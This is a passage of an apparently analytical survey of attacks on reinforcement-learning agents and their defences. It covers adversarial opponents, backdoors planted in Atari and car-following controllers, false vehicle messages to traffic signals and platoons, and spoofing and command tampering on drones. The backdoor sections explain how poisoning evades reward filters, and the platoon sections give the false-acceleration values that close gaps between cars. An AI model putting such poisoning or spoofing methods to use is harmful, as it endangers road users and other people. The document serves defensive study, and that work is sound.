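### Opponents and overridden actions

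When an agent shares its environment with other agents, an attacker can control one of them. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained players to beat fixed opponents in contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker often won without standing up, by collapsing into postures that made the runner fall over. The runner failed because it was responding to accurate observations of behaviour it had never met in training. It coped with this attack far better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it.

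Even a highly skilled agent can be vulnerable to attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The opponent is weak at ordinary Go. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger to it. The opponent could consult KataGo's network while choosing moves, but human experts later used the same strategy without a computer's help.

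*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Stopping existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

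Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, improved on Gleave and colleagues' method, which rewards the attacker only for winning. They had the language model GPT-4o write more detailed rewards suited to each victim, such as a bonus for unbalancing it. This took four rounds of trial and revision. The attacker then trained further on the moments when the victim's mistakes were most damaging. The attacker could see the victim's observations but not its weights.

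In three contests between simulated robots, the older method succeeded in 37 to 68% of games and the new one in 65 to 91%. In three motorway tasks, the older method's success rates were 27 to 33% and the new one's were 54 to 60%. Jiang and colleagues tested no defence and gave no success rates for an ordinary opponent as a comparison. In a related test, the driving agents failed in 39 to 43% of runs even when nobody interfered with their actions, so some of the attacker's successes may have been accidents that would have happened anyway.

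Jiang and colleagues also tested an attack that overrides an agent's actions, replacing some of them with random ones. When the replacements came at randomly chosen moments, the failure rate rose by 3 to 6 percentage points across the six tasks. The same number of replacements raised it by 23 to 35 points when they came at moments the researchers' method had identified as critical. As with Lin and colleagues' image attack, good timing made a small amount of interference effective.

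A player with a fixed policy is vulnerable to an opponent who can practise against it, whether or not that policy was learned. In Behzadan and Munir's experiments, a rival car learned to ram both a car driven by a learned policy and one driven by a model-predictive controller.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that an adversary plants during training and that appears only when the agent observes a chosen trigger. In a video game, the trigger might be a small grey patch in a corner of the screen. The adversary adds the patch to a few training frames and falsifies the rewards to favour a particular action whenever the patch is present. The agent learns the game from the rest of its experience and plays well until the patch appears.

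Kiourti and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in Atari agents in *TrojDRL* (2020), in some cases by tampering with only 0.025% of the training data. This result supports Huang and colleagues' argument much better than the platoon and drone examples do, because the adversary corrupts what the agent learns and an ordinary test of the finished policy would not reveal the corruption.

Many early backdoor attacks relied on rewards far outside the game's normal range, which a simple filter can discard. Rathbun and colleagues evaded such filters in *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When an action led to a high return, their adversary adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent learns that the target action earned the return, although every reward is within the normal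 range.

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti et al., 2022) proposes a defence that filters triggers out of the agent's observations. Engineers first run the agent in a copy of the environment that they know to be free of triggers and record the patterns in its observations. Once the agent is deployed, they remove anything that does not fit those patterns before the policy receives the observation. This removed the triggers in two Atari games, but it requires a clean environment and a trigger that is foreign to it. A grey patch in a game meets the second condition, but an unusual combination of vehicle speeds, which would suit an attack on a car-following controller, does not, because it consists of ordinary traffic.

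### Cars that lie to traffic lights

Most of these attackers need access to the model's weights, a live feed or influence over training. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) assumes much less. Its attackers are drivers who want shorter trips, and they falsify only the messages their own cars send.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | Live access to the agent's inputs | Knowledge of the policy |
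|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Images | Reads and replaces them | Policy, Q-values and defences |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Map image and unit data | Reads and replaces them | Weights |
| *Reward-Preserving Attacks* | Sensor readings | Reads and replaces them | Weights |
| Wang and Liu | Objects in place at the start | None | Weights |
| Jiang and colleagues | Its own moves in the game | Reads them | None |
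| Qu and colleagues | Its own cars' reports | Sends some of them | None |

The setting is a simulation of Monaco's road network with 30 signalled junctions. Each car reports its presence by radio, and a learned controller at each junction uses the reports to decide which road gets a green light. Of the 493 cars, 30 collude. Each colluding car can claim to be up to ten vehicles, which Qu and colleagues consider possible because it might carry several digital certificates. The colluding cars have no access to the controllers' policy, so they use reinforcement learning to work out how many vehicles to claim at each junction.

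| What the 30 cars report | Their average wait (seconds) | Other cars' average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle each, the truth | 15.33 | 25.31 |
| Five vehicles each | 4.60 | 34.51 |
| Ten vehicles each | 1.95 | 37.59 |
| A number chosen by the learned strategy | 1.15 | 40.93 |

With the learned strategy, the colluding cars hardly wait, while the other cars wait 62% longer on average. Over whole journeys, the 30 colluding cars save a total of about seven minutes, and the other 463 lose a total of about two hours. The losses varied widely across the five runs, so the two-hour figure is rough.

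Cars that always claim to be ten vehicles need no training and still get 94% of the reduction in waiting time that the learned strategy brings. An impatient driver would therefore have no reason to learn the strategy, which Qu and colleagues estimate might take at least a year on real roads.

The success of such a crude lie also suggests that the learned controller is not the main weakness. A hand-written rule that gives the green light to the longest reported queue would make the same mistake. Qu and colleagues attacked only signals with learned controllers, so their experiment cannot show whether learning makes the problem better or worse.

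In tests with 5 to 30 colluding cars, larger groups saved more time in total but less per car, because members arriving from different directions competed for the same green light.

Qu and colleagues suggest three defences but do not test them: strict certification of vehicles, real-time anomaly detection, and frequent updates to the signals' policy. With certification, a car that can prove only one identity cannot pass for ten. An anomaly detector could compare the cars' reports with counts from a sensor in the road surface, which would register each car only once. Frequent updates might hinder cars that are still learning a strategy, but would do little against a driver who always claims to be ten cars. They could even make the policy worse, because a controller that retrains on the reports also trains on the false ones.

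## Experiments on vehicle platoons

In the Monaco simulation, cars that sent false information could make other drivers wait but could not control their throttle or brakes. In a platoon, one car's message directly affects how hard the next car accelerates. Huang and Zhu also use platoons as their example of the danger, although the experiment they cited for it involved racing cars.

### Sensors, radio and short gaps

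A car with adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead by radar, lidar or camera and adjusts its speed to keep a set gap. In a platoon, cars also report their own motion to each other by radio. Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, give a typical rule for the acceleration u that a follower commands:

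u = 0.7e + 1.0ė + a

Here e is the actual gap minus the target gap in metres, ė is the rate at which e changes, and a is the acceleration that the car ahead reports. The target gap is 5 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 0.6 seconds, or 20 metres at 90 km/h. The follower can calculate e and ė from its own measurements. Knowing a lets it brake as soon as the car ahead does, before the gap begins to shrink.

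Under this rule, if the platoon is cruising at 90 km/h and the messages overstate a by a constant 3.5 m/s², the follower closes in until the sensor terms cancel the overstatement, which happens when 0.7e = −3.5. The gap then settles at 15 metres instead of 20. An overstatement of 14 m/s² would reduce the gap to zero. At 36 km/h the target gap is only 11 metres, so 7.7 m/s² would be enough.

Followers depend on the radio because platoons are most useful when the gaps are short. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2024) states that the largest fuel savings come at gaps of about 5 to 10 metres. At 90 km/h a car covers six metres in 0.24 seconds, so a follower at that distance will hit the car ahead if both brake equally hard and the follower starts more than 0.24 seconds late.

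Small errors can also grow along the line, just as each driver in a traffic jam brakes a little harder than the one in front. Engineers call a platoon string stable if these errors shrink towards the rear. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, cite a study in which a controller that used only sensors was string stable at a gap of 2.2 seconds. That is 55 metres at 90 km/h, a distance at which there is little reason to form a platoon.

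### Crashes without any learning

Van der Heijden and colleagues tested three hand-designed controllers in simulated platoons of eight cars. The platoons drove at average speeds from 50 to 150 km/h, and the leader sped up and slowed down in a five-second cycle. In some runs the radio messages stopped arriving, and in others car 3, one of the followers, sent a false position, speed or acceleration.

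The constant-spacing controller keeps a fixed gap, which the researchers set to different values from 5 to 20 metres. It combines the measured distance with the speeds and accelerations that the leader and the car ahead report. The Ploeg controller keeps a gap that grows with speed, and estimates the acceleration of the car ahead if messages stop. The consensus controller uses the reported position, speed and acceleration of every car in the platoon, including those behind, and keeps a larger gap.

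Crash speeds in the table are the difference in speed between the two cars when they collide:

| Attack | Constant spacing | Ploeg | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Crashes at 1.0 to 4.3 m/s | Crashes at 0.6 m/s, only when driving at 50 km/h | Crashes at 1.0 to 2.3 m/s, only at 50 and 80 km/h |
| False position | No crash | No crash | Crashes at 2 to 9 m/s |
| False speed | Crashes | No crash | No crash, but larger spacing errors |
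| False acceleration | Crashes | Crashes | No crash, slightly larger spacing errors |

Every controller crashed under at least one attack, but the attacks that worked depended on the data the controller used. False position reports harmed only the consensus controller, the only one that uses them. It tolerated false speeds and accelerations, probably because it uses reports from all the cars, so a single car sending false data has less influence.

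The constant-spacing controller was the most vulnerable to jamming. In each five-second cycle there was a window of at least two seconds in which losing messages led to a crash, and even a 20-metre gap did not always prevent one. The jamming began while the leader was accelerating, and the cars probably crashed because, after those ahead had begun to slow down, the followers kept using the last acceleration they had received. The Ploeg controller, which replaces the missing value with an estimate, did much better.

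These were mostly low-speed impacts. A difference of 4.3 m/s is about 15 km/h, and the worst case, 9 m/s, is about 32 km/h. But the simulator could not reliably model pile-ups, so van der Heijden and colleagues recorded only the first collision. The effect on the cars behind, which may be travelling at 100 km/h a few metres apart, could matter much more.

The false values were also extreme, with accelerations of up to 30 m/s², about three times what an ordinary car can reach when braking. Van der Heijden and colleagues chose these values to find the greatest effect, and they acknowledged that plausibility checks could catch such attacks fairly easily.

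### Why signatures are not enough

The standards for car-to-car radio require a digital signature on each message, which lets the receiver check that the message came from a car with a valid certificate and that nobody altered it on the way. Synchronised clocks prevent an attacker from replaying old messages. In a platoon that implements all this correctly, an outsider between two cars cannot change what they send each other, but can still jam the channel, because jamming requires no certificate.

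A signature does not show that a message's contents are true. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls a member of the platoon, perhaps through malware in its entertainment system or by tampering with the car. This car signs its false messages with a genuine key. The authorities can revoke its certificate once somebody notices the attack, but the platoon may have crashed by then.

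The receiver has to compare the message with something else. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an earlier design that checks whether the movement of the car ahead matches its messages, and switches to sensors alone if it does not.

A check that relies on the messages themselves is weaker. In *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons*, Eslami and Pirani (2025) study hand-designed controllers and a detector that compares each car's own state with the states its neighbours report. They show that an attacker can lead some or all of the followers along a route the attacker chooses while the discrepancy between these states falls to zero. The attack is much like teaching a target policy to a learner, although these controllers do not learn. They also find that the choice of control rule can limit which of these attacks are possible.

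### A learned controller with a backdoor

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, attacked a learned controller in a related setting. They simulated 21 cars on a circular track 230 metres long. Human drivers on such a track tend to produce waves of stopping and starting, even when nothing blocks the road. One car used a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning, which observed that car and the one ahead. It smoothed out the waves in about 50 seconds. Like a controller in a platoon, it had to follow closely without a collision, but these cars were not a platoon because the others behaved like human drivers.

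Wang and colleagues then planted a backdoor by retraining the controller on a mix of genuine data and false examples. The trigger was a specific combination of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, which the driver ahead could create by slowing down. In many countries the car behind is legally at fault in a rear-end collision, so the researchers call this an insurance attack.

In one run, the car with the backdoored controller was 2.2 metres behind a car driving 1.8 m/s slower. It accelerated and hit the slower car within a second, at a closing speed of roughly 2.5 m/s. In the same situation, the original controller braked hard and avoided the collision. The attack succeeded from all 20 random starting arrangements. Without the trigger, the two controllers earned almost the same average reward, 468.2 for the backdoored controller and 469.2 for the original.

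This is the clearest case in car-following of harm from corrupted training. The car's measurements were all true, but the attacker needed access to the controller before it went into service, as a dishonest supplier might have. The false examples were pairs of situations and actions, without rewards, so the same method should also work on a network that learned to drive by copying people.

A dishonest supplier could also hide a harmful rule in hand-written software, but a reviewer can read that software and may find the rule. Wang and colleagues' controller, by contrast, is a network with two layers of 256 neurons and about 67,000 weights, none of which contains the instruction to crash on its own.

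Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems*, propose a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. Their method, randomised smoothing, averages the controller's commands over many noisy copies of its inputs. A trigger that depends on a narrow combination of speeds and distance then loses most of its effect, because most of the noisy copies no longer match that combination. In their simulation, this neutralised every trigger sample and the controller still relieved congestion. But they chose the amount of noise using triggers generated in the same way as the original attack, so the result is little evidence that the defence would work against a backdoor of a different design.

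### Learned followers and false measurements

A limited literature search found no experiment in which falsified measurements caused a learned platoon follower to crash. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the platoon example, and the search may have missed one. The closest studies each differ from it in an important way.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) falsified the observations of a policy that had learned to avoid pedestrians rather than to drive in a platoon. Collisions rose sharply as the false readings moved further from the true values, and random noise had a similar effect. A version that allowed for errors in its readings when choosing actions had fewer collisions. There is no obvious reason a learned car-following policy would be immune to the same problem. However, the study did not compare the learned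 policy with a hand-designed one given the same false readings.

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) tested learned car-following policies against an adversary that controlled the lead car and falsified nothing. The adversary learned to drive so that the car behind would hit it. The follower trained by reinforcement learning resisted better than one trained to imitate a driver. It collided rarely, and only in tests at speeds higher than those it had met in training.

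*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) falsified the camera images that a cruise-control system interpreted with a neural network, making the car accelerate towards the one ahead. The attack succeeded every time in four high-risk simulated scenarios when no safety system intervened. The network was not trained by reinforcement learning, so the study matters for platoons mainly because it shows that attackers can also exploit a car's own sensors.

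### Learned platoons on unreliable radio

Recent work on learned platoon control deals more with poor radio reception than with attackers. In *DCT-MARL*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained the five followers in a simulated six-car platoon to cope with late and lost messages. The leader's movements came from recordings of congested traffic on a Californian motorway. Each follower's observations included the length of the delay and its own past commands, which are the usual remedy for late signals. Each follower also learned which other cars' messages to rely on.

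Xu and colleagues scored how far each car strayed from its proper gap and speed, with lower scores being better:

| Controller | First follower | Last follower |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based, without learning | 0.109 | 0.312 |
| An earlier learned controller | 0.097 | 0.221 |
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.103 |

Errors almost tripled from the front of the platoon to the rear with the optimisation-based controller, but rose by only a fifth with DCT-MARL. A learner can evidently cope with incomplete feedback if it has trained with it. However, Xu and colleagues give no collision counts, and random losses are easier to handle than losses timed by an adversary.

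The followers' policies do not change after training, so a false reward could not mislead them on the road, but a false speed or position still could.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) uses learning only while a car is joining a platoon. The agent chooses when to speed up, slow down or change lanes, and a hand-designed controller takes over once the car is in the platoon's lane. With the best of three learning algorithms, about 98% of attempts succeeded and under 1% ended in a collision. These results are good for a simulation, but a road authority could hardly accept a collision rate close to 1%.

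Yin and colleagues tested a fixed rule that overrides the agent, for example by forbidding a lane change that would put the joining car within two seconds of a collision. In the heaviest platoon traffic, collisions fell almost to zero, and the cars abandoned between 3% and 8% of their attempts. However, the tests did not include an attacker, and the researchers assume that information about surrounding vehicles arrives in time over the radio network. The rule uses the same information as the agent, so a false report could mislead both.

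### A filter that trusts only the sensors

Lyons and colleagues avoid this problem with a safety filter that uses only the car's own sensors. Their follower's command is the sum of a sensor part and a radio part. For a target gap of 6 metres at 90 km/h, the sensor part is

2.46 × (g − 6) − 8.69w − 0.28 × (v − 25)

where g is the gap in metres, v is the follower's speed and w is how much faster it is driving than the car ahead, both in m/s. The last term pulls every car towards an agreed speed of 25 m/s, which helps to stop disturbances from growing along the line when there is no radio.

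When the gap is at most 3.5 seconds multiplied by w, the filter discards the radio part and the sensor part commands full braking. Lyons and colleagues set the top speed at 100 km/h and maximum braking at 0.8 g, so a car needs 3.5 seconds to stop from top speed. The filter also caps the acceleration that the radio part can command, so that emergency braking is rarely necessary.

A short calculation shows why this prevents a collision. Let b be the maximum braking and V the top speed, and suppose that the car ahead also brakes as hard as it can. It stops after (v − w)/b seconds. Until then both cars slow down at the same rate, so the gap shrinks by w(v − w)/b. The follower is now moving at speed w and needs another w²/(2b) to stop. The total is

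wv/b − w²/(2b)

which is less than wV/b, the gap at which the filter intervened. At 25 m/s with w = 1, the filter intervenes at 3.5 metres and the follower uses up about 3.1.

This reasoning holds no matter how the car calculates the radio part, which could come from an optimisation method, a learned policy or numbers chosen by the attacker. But it assumes that the sensors are accurate, that both cars can brake equally hard and that the brakes respond at once. A heavily loaded lorry behind a light car would need different settings.

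Lyons and colleagues tested the filter in simulated platoons of eleven cars. Every follower received false accelerations for 100 seconds, and then the leader made an emergency stop. They ran 1,000 simulations of each kind of false signal and switched off attack detection. The table gives the share of cars that avoided a collision during the emergency stop:

| Controller | Constant false signal | Wave-shaped | Random |
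|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive, 40 steps ahead | 8% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Model-predictive, 20 steps ahead | 54% | 28% | 50% |
| Robust control | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensor control with safety filter | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of these controllers involves learning. All of them avoided almost all collisions until the emergency stop, so the false data alone was rarely enough to cause a crash. The robust controller's failures are also weak evidence of the effect of false data, because its design does not account for emergency braking, and Lyons and colleagues show that a long enough platoon would crash even without false data.

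With the filtered controller, the smallest gap under a constant false signal was 4 metres, which matches the calculation for the sensor part alone. A false acceleration of 4.9 m/s², the most a car in this simulation can produce, shortens the gap by 4.9/2.46, or 2 metres. Much of the protection therefore comes from making the car respond strongly to its own sensors, with the filter as a backup for emergencies.

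Lyons and colleagues also tested the system on four small robot cars travelling at about 1 m/s. False messages changed the gaps between the cars but caused no collision. When they switched on attack detection, the following car identified the false data within a few seconds and stopped using it. The platoon can then move the compromised car to the rear, where no other car depends on its messages. An attacker can still waste fuel by lengthening the gaps, and the guarantee fails if the attacker can falsify the distance sensor's readings. Lyons and colleagues consider such falsification unlikely because it would require a device close to the car.

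### Learning as the defence

Vyas and Dey use reinforcement learning to protect a following car whose controller was designed by hand. Their simulated attacker adds 10 m/s² to the reported acceleration of the car ahead and falsifies the readings of a current sensor in the follower's battery. Without a defence, the gap between the cars falls below 5 metres, their minimum safe distance. A learned agent defends the follower by adding a correction to its controller's command, which keeps the gap close to normal. This defence works against false accelerations of up to 15 m/s² but fails above that because the correction cannot exceed 10 m/s².

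The agent trained in a simulator against many combinations of false signals, so its rewards were trustworthy. It detects an attack by comparing the car's measured motion with a prediction. That prediction depends on a model that supplies the speed and acceleration of the car ahead without using the radio. This is a generous assumption, since a follower with that information would have little need for messages. Vyas and Dey also compare their defender only with no defence. A rule that rejected any reported acceleration beyond what a car can physically achieve might have stopped the strongest attacks without any learning.

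### Whether learning adds to the danger

There is no good evidence that learning makes platoons more vulnerable to false or missing messages. Hand-designed platoons crash when their messages are false, and learned ones probably would too. A fair test would give the same false messages to a learned follower and to the three controllers that van der Heijden and colleagues studied. DCT-MARL's good results under packet loss suggest that the learned follower would not necessarily do worse.

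Learning makes it harder to predict what a controller will do. Lyons and colleagues could use a formula that guarantees string stability and safe braking to choose the numbers in their sensor rule. Engineers usually have to judge a learned policy by testing it, but tests can miss a backdoor or a weakness at unfamiliar speeds.

A safety filter can contain some of this extra risk, because Lyons and colleagues' proof allows a learned policy to replace the radio part. They did not test a learned policy, but the backdoored car on the circular track gives an idea of how the filter would act. That car was about 1.2 seconds from a collision when it began to accelerate. With the highway settings, the filter would already have discarded the learned command and applied the brakes.

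## Drones and combat aircraft

The platoon safety filter works because a car's own distance sensor is usually trustworthy. A drone often has no equally trustworthy sensor, because it gets its position from satellite radio signals, which an adversary can imitate.

Huang and Zhu give an example, without citing evidence, in which terrorists hijack drones that use reinforcement learning and command them to crash as weapons. An adversary might try to do this by tampering with a drone's training. They might also seize the operator's command link or feed the drone false navigation signals, and neither of these attacks requires a drone that has learned anything.

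### Taking over the command link

A drone controlled by radio will follow commands from anyone who can send valid ones, whether or not it uses a learned policy. If the operator only sets a destination and the policy chooses the route, learned obstacle avoidance could even hinder an intruder who wants to crash the drone into a building, because a policy trained to fly around buildings will tend to avoid the target too.

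Recent work on attacks against learned flight control has focused on other routes. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) excludes attacks on the ground station, the mission plan and the communication link. Xu and Zhu (2015) assume the attacker has already taken control, so their paper does not show how hard it is to do so.

Autonomy can also make a drone less dependent on its link to a pilot. If an adversary jams that link, the pilot can no longer steer the drone, but a drone that navigates on its own may still finish its mission.

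### False positions and true pictures

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) notes that most earlier studies of spoofing (sending false satellite signals) concerned drones with simple missions, such as flying to a given point. The earlier researchers tried to change the drones' paths or trigger their emergency routines, so spoofing also threatens drones that don't use machine learning.

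Jung and colleagues asked whether spoofing could also make a drone flown by a learned policy collide with an obstacle that its camera can see. They trained the policy by deep reinforcement learning in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. Every tenth of a second, the policy's network receives the distance and direction to the destination and a depth image, which shows the distance to everything in view. The network then chooses a speed and a turn.

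In one experiment, the attacker knew the policy's parameters and could give the drone any false position. The drone crashed, but Jung and colleagues accept that an attacker would struggle to meet these conditions in practice. Their more realistic attacker knows only the drone's position, from radar or by watching it, and must get past the checks in PX4, a widely used autopilot program. PX4 compares each position reading with its own prediction and ignores readings that differ too much. In a separate simulator, this check limited the false drift to about one metre per second.

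Jung and colleagues then applied that limit in AirSim. An obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone, and the destination was 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. In both layouts, the drone avoided the obstacle when given its true position and hit it when given a false one.

The drone had an accurate depth image of the obstacle throughout. It did not depend on a map to avoid obstacles, in which case a wrong position would be expected to cause a crash. Jung and colleagues attribute the collisions to the design of the network, which handles both navigation and obstacle avoidance. The position data enters the network late and strongly influences the chosen action, so a false position can outweigh an accurate depth image. The researchers did not test this explanation against a different design. A separate rule that stopped the drone whenever the depth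 image showed something close would not use the position, and should have prevented both collisions. If the explanation is right, a network of the same design trained to imitate human pilots could have the same weakness.

Jung and colleagues report a few example flights, without a success rate or a comparison with a conventional controller. They also never ran the autopilot and the learned policy together. In their test, the drone hit an obstacle that was already close to its route. Such a collision would be enough to destroy a drone, but steering one into a crowd somewhere else is harder, and they did not attempt it.

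### Training with false sensors

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, to reach its destination while an attacker falsified its sensors. During training, a network called the teacher encoder receives the sensor readings and details of the attack that only a simulator can supply: which sensor is false, by how much and for how long. It condenses all this into 20 numbers, and the policy learns to fly using those instead of the raw readings. A second network, the student encoder, then learns to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 steps of sensor data alone. Only the student encoder and the policy would go on a real drone.

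This can work because a drone's sensors measure some of the same motion. If the satellite receiver shows the drone sliding sideways while the motion sensors show steady flight, one of them must be wrong.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with two other controllers. One learned by adversarial training, in which an opponent that causes disturbances learns alongside the policy. The other was a hybrid of a learned policy and a PID controller, a standard hand-tuned rule that corrects errors according to their size, duration and rate of change. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within five metres of its goal. Each cell gives the share of missions that succeeded, followed by the share that ended in a crash:

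| Falsified sensor | Hybrid | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 40%, 50% | 82%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Gyroscope | 32%, 60% | 78%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Accelerometer | 30%, 50% | 80%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Magnetometer (compass) | 62%, 15% | 92%, 0% | 94%, 0% |
| Optical flow (ground motion) | 46%, 30% | 83%, 0% | 90%, 0% |

A learned policy without an encoder crashed every time under the satellite and gyroscope attacks.

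ARMOR's lead over adversarial training is small here, but it grows when the attack is unfamiliar. After training only with false satellite positions, ARMOR completed 60% of missions with false gyroscope readings and never crashed, while the adversarially trained policy completed none and crashed in 60%. When they were trained with false gyroscope readings and tested with false satellite positions, ARMOR completed 70% and the adversarially trained policy 5%. ARMOR completed only 50 to 55% when an unfamiliar attack falsified two sensors at once, probably because fewer true readings remained to compare with the false ones.

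Slow attacks were also harder to resist. When the false position drifted away gradually, ARMOR still avoided every crash and completed 81% of missions, but its average position error rose from 0.1 to 3.2 metres. Drones that used adversarial training instead crashed in 18% of these missions.

These results don't show whether a learned controller is more vulnerable than a conventional one. Dash and colleagues compare ARMOR with a pure PID controller only when there is no attack, and the two perform equally well in that case. The hybrid controller did badly under attack, but it is partly learned, so its failures could come from either part.

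Dash and colleagues also explain why a safety filter may not help a drone. The filter forbids unsafe actions based on the drone's measured position, so a false reading can make a dangerous action look safe.

### Practising against the wrong attack

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained a simulated drone to cross airspace full of moving obstacles that broadcast their positions. They used a curriculum in which each stage altered the drone's observations more strongly than the last, in whatever direction did the most harm. They also kept the distribution of the learner's errors (the bracketed term in the Q-learning update) close to that of the previous stage, so that the policy would not lose what it had already learned.

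The curriculum policy was then tested on satellite spoofing, which was not part of its training. When a constant offset made its position reading wrong, it reached the destination within 500 steps in 99 to 100% of missions, compared with 20 to 24% for the best existing method for training robust policies. An ordinary policy with no defence did much worse than the curriculum policy but better than several of the robust ones. Training against one kind of attack can therefore leave a policy less prepared for another, as with the kitchen agent that learned to ignore tiny changes but then failed because of an onion.

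The drone gets its position only from the satellite receiver, so no policy could have detected or corrected a constant offset. The curriculum policy must have achieved its near-perfect score because the offset was small enough for a steady flyer to arrive anyway. The other policies probably failed because a slightly unfamiliar input made them wander until time ran out. The score also measures only whether the drone arrived, not whether it flew safely. In a separate test with eight obstacles, the curriculum policy came into conflict with them less often than the policy from which its training had started. The offset in that test was 0.05 units, compared with a safety radius of 1.5 units around the drone.

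Panda and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the drone seem farther from a nearby obstacle than it is. Most policies still reached the goal, and the median flight under the curriculum policy took up to 22% fewer steps than under the best of the other robust policies. The curriculum policy also had the smallest gap between perceived and true clearance, and Panda and colleagues conclude that it represents the danger more accurately. However, the attack operates only near obstacles, so a policy that passes them at a greater distance would show the same small gap without representing the danger any more accurately.

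The study proves that an unfamiliar attack can do only limited harm if it produces errors distributed much like those in the last stage of training. An engineer cannot check this condition for an attack nobody has seen yet. The study compares only learned policies, so it does not show how a conventional navigation program would have handled the attacks.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) simulate a drone that carries several trained policies and learns during flight which one to use. It completed more conflict-free flights than a drone with a single robust policy. But its choice depends on feedback during flight, which a frozen policy does not use. If the drone derives that feedback from falsified readings, the attack could also mislead its choice of policy.

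### Commands altered on board

Salehi and Pattabiraman study an intruder in the drone's own software who changes the policy's commands before the motors carry them out.

The ASGARD defence puts a small network, called a monitor, between the drone's policy and its motors. At each step, the monitor receives the policy's command, a summary of the drone's recent motion and a prediction of its next state, then sends the motors a corrected command. ASGARD uses a teacher-student setup similar to that of ARMOR, which Pattabiraman also worked on.

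The simulated quadcopter takes four commands. Pitch moves it forwards or backwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed. The table again gives successes followed by crashes:

| Altered command | Learned policy alone | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18%, 69% | 25%, 57% | 95%, 0% |
| Roll | 19%, 80% | 23%, 75% | 94%, 0% |
| Thrust | 61%, 3% | 68%, 0% | 97%, 0% |
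| Gain | 64%, 35% | 85%, 14% | 94%, 0% |
| All four | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 67%, 10% |

ARMOR helped little because it cannot correct a command once the policy has issued it. ASGARD also worked fairly well against attacks it had not trained on. After training on altered pitch alone, it completed 77% of missions when the attacker altered one of the other three commands. After training on altered gain alone, it averaged 74%, but only 44% when the attacker altered pitch.

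Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that an intruder can change the drone's commands but not the policy or the encoder, which are stored in read-only memory. A simpler remedy would therefore be to run the policy again where the monitor sits, which should reproduce the original command exactly. They did not test this, so it is unclear what the learned monitor adds. With either method, an intruder could still alter the final command in the short interval before it reaches the motors.

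The study includes no conventional controller, but a hand-written program's commands also pass through memory, and the same intruder could change them there.

### Tampering with a drone's training

None of these simulated attacks on drones involves sabotaging the policy's training. The evidence that such sabotage can work comes from backdoors in other systems, such as the Atari agents and the car on the circular track.

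A drone with a similar backdoor might pass its tests, fly normally for months, and dive when its camera detected a chosen sign. This would be a much better example than a hijacked radio link for the claim that reinforcement learning lets terrorists weaponise drones. The adversary would not need to control the drone in flight, but would need access to the developer's simulator, training data or finished network. Results from a video game and a simulated car make a drone backdoor plausible, but they don't show how hard it would be to plant one in a professional developer's system.

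### A learned pilot in a fighter

Learned policies have already flown combat aircraft in tests. The German defence company Helsing (2025) announced that its agent Centaur took control of a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab, over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur practised air combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fight at long distance using sensors and missiles. It flew the manoeuvres against a Gripen flown by a human and signalled to its own pilot when to fire. The pilot could take back control at any time.

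Centaur learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent improves by competing against itself. Sprenger reports in Defense News that Centaur trained in a Gripen simulator and gained what the companies calculate as 50 years of pilot experience. Helsing says Centaur can acquire decades of experience in 24 hours.

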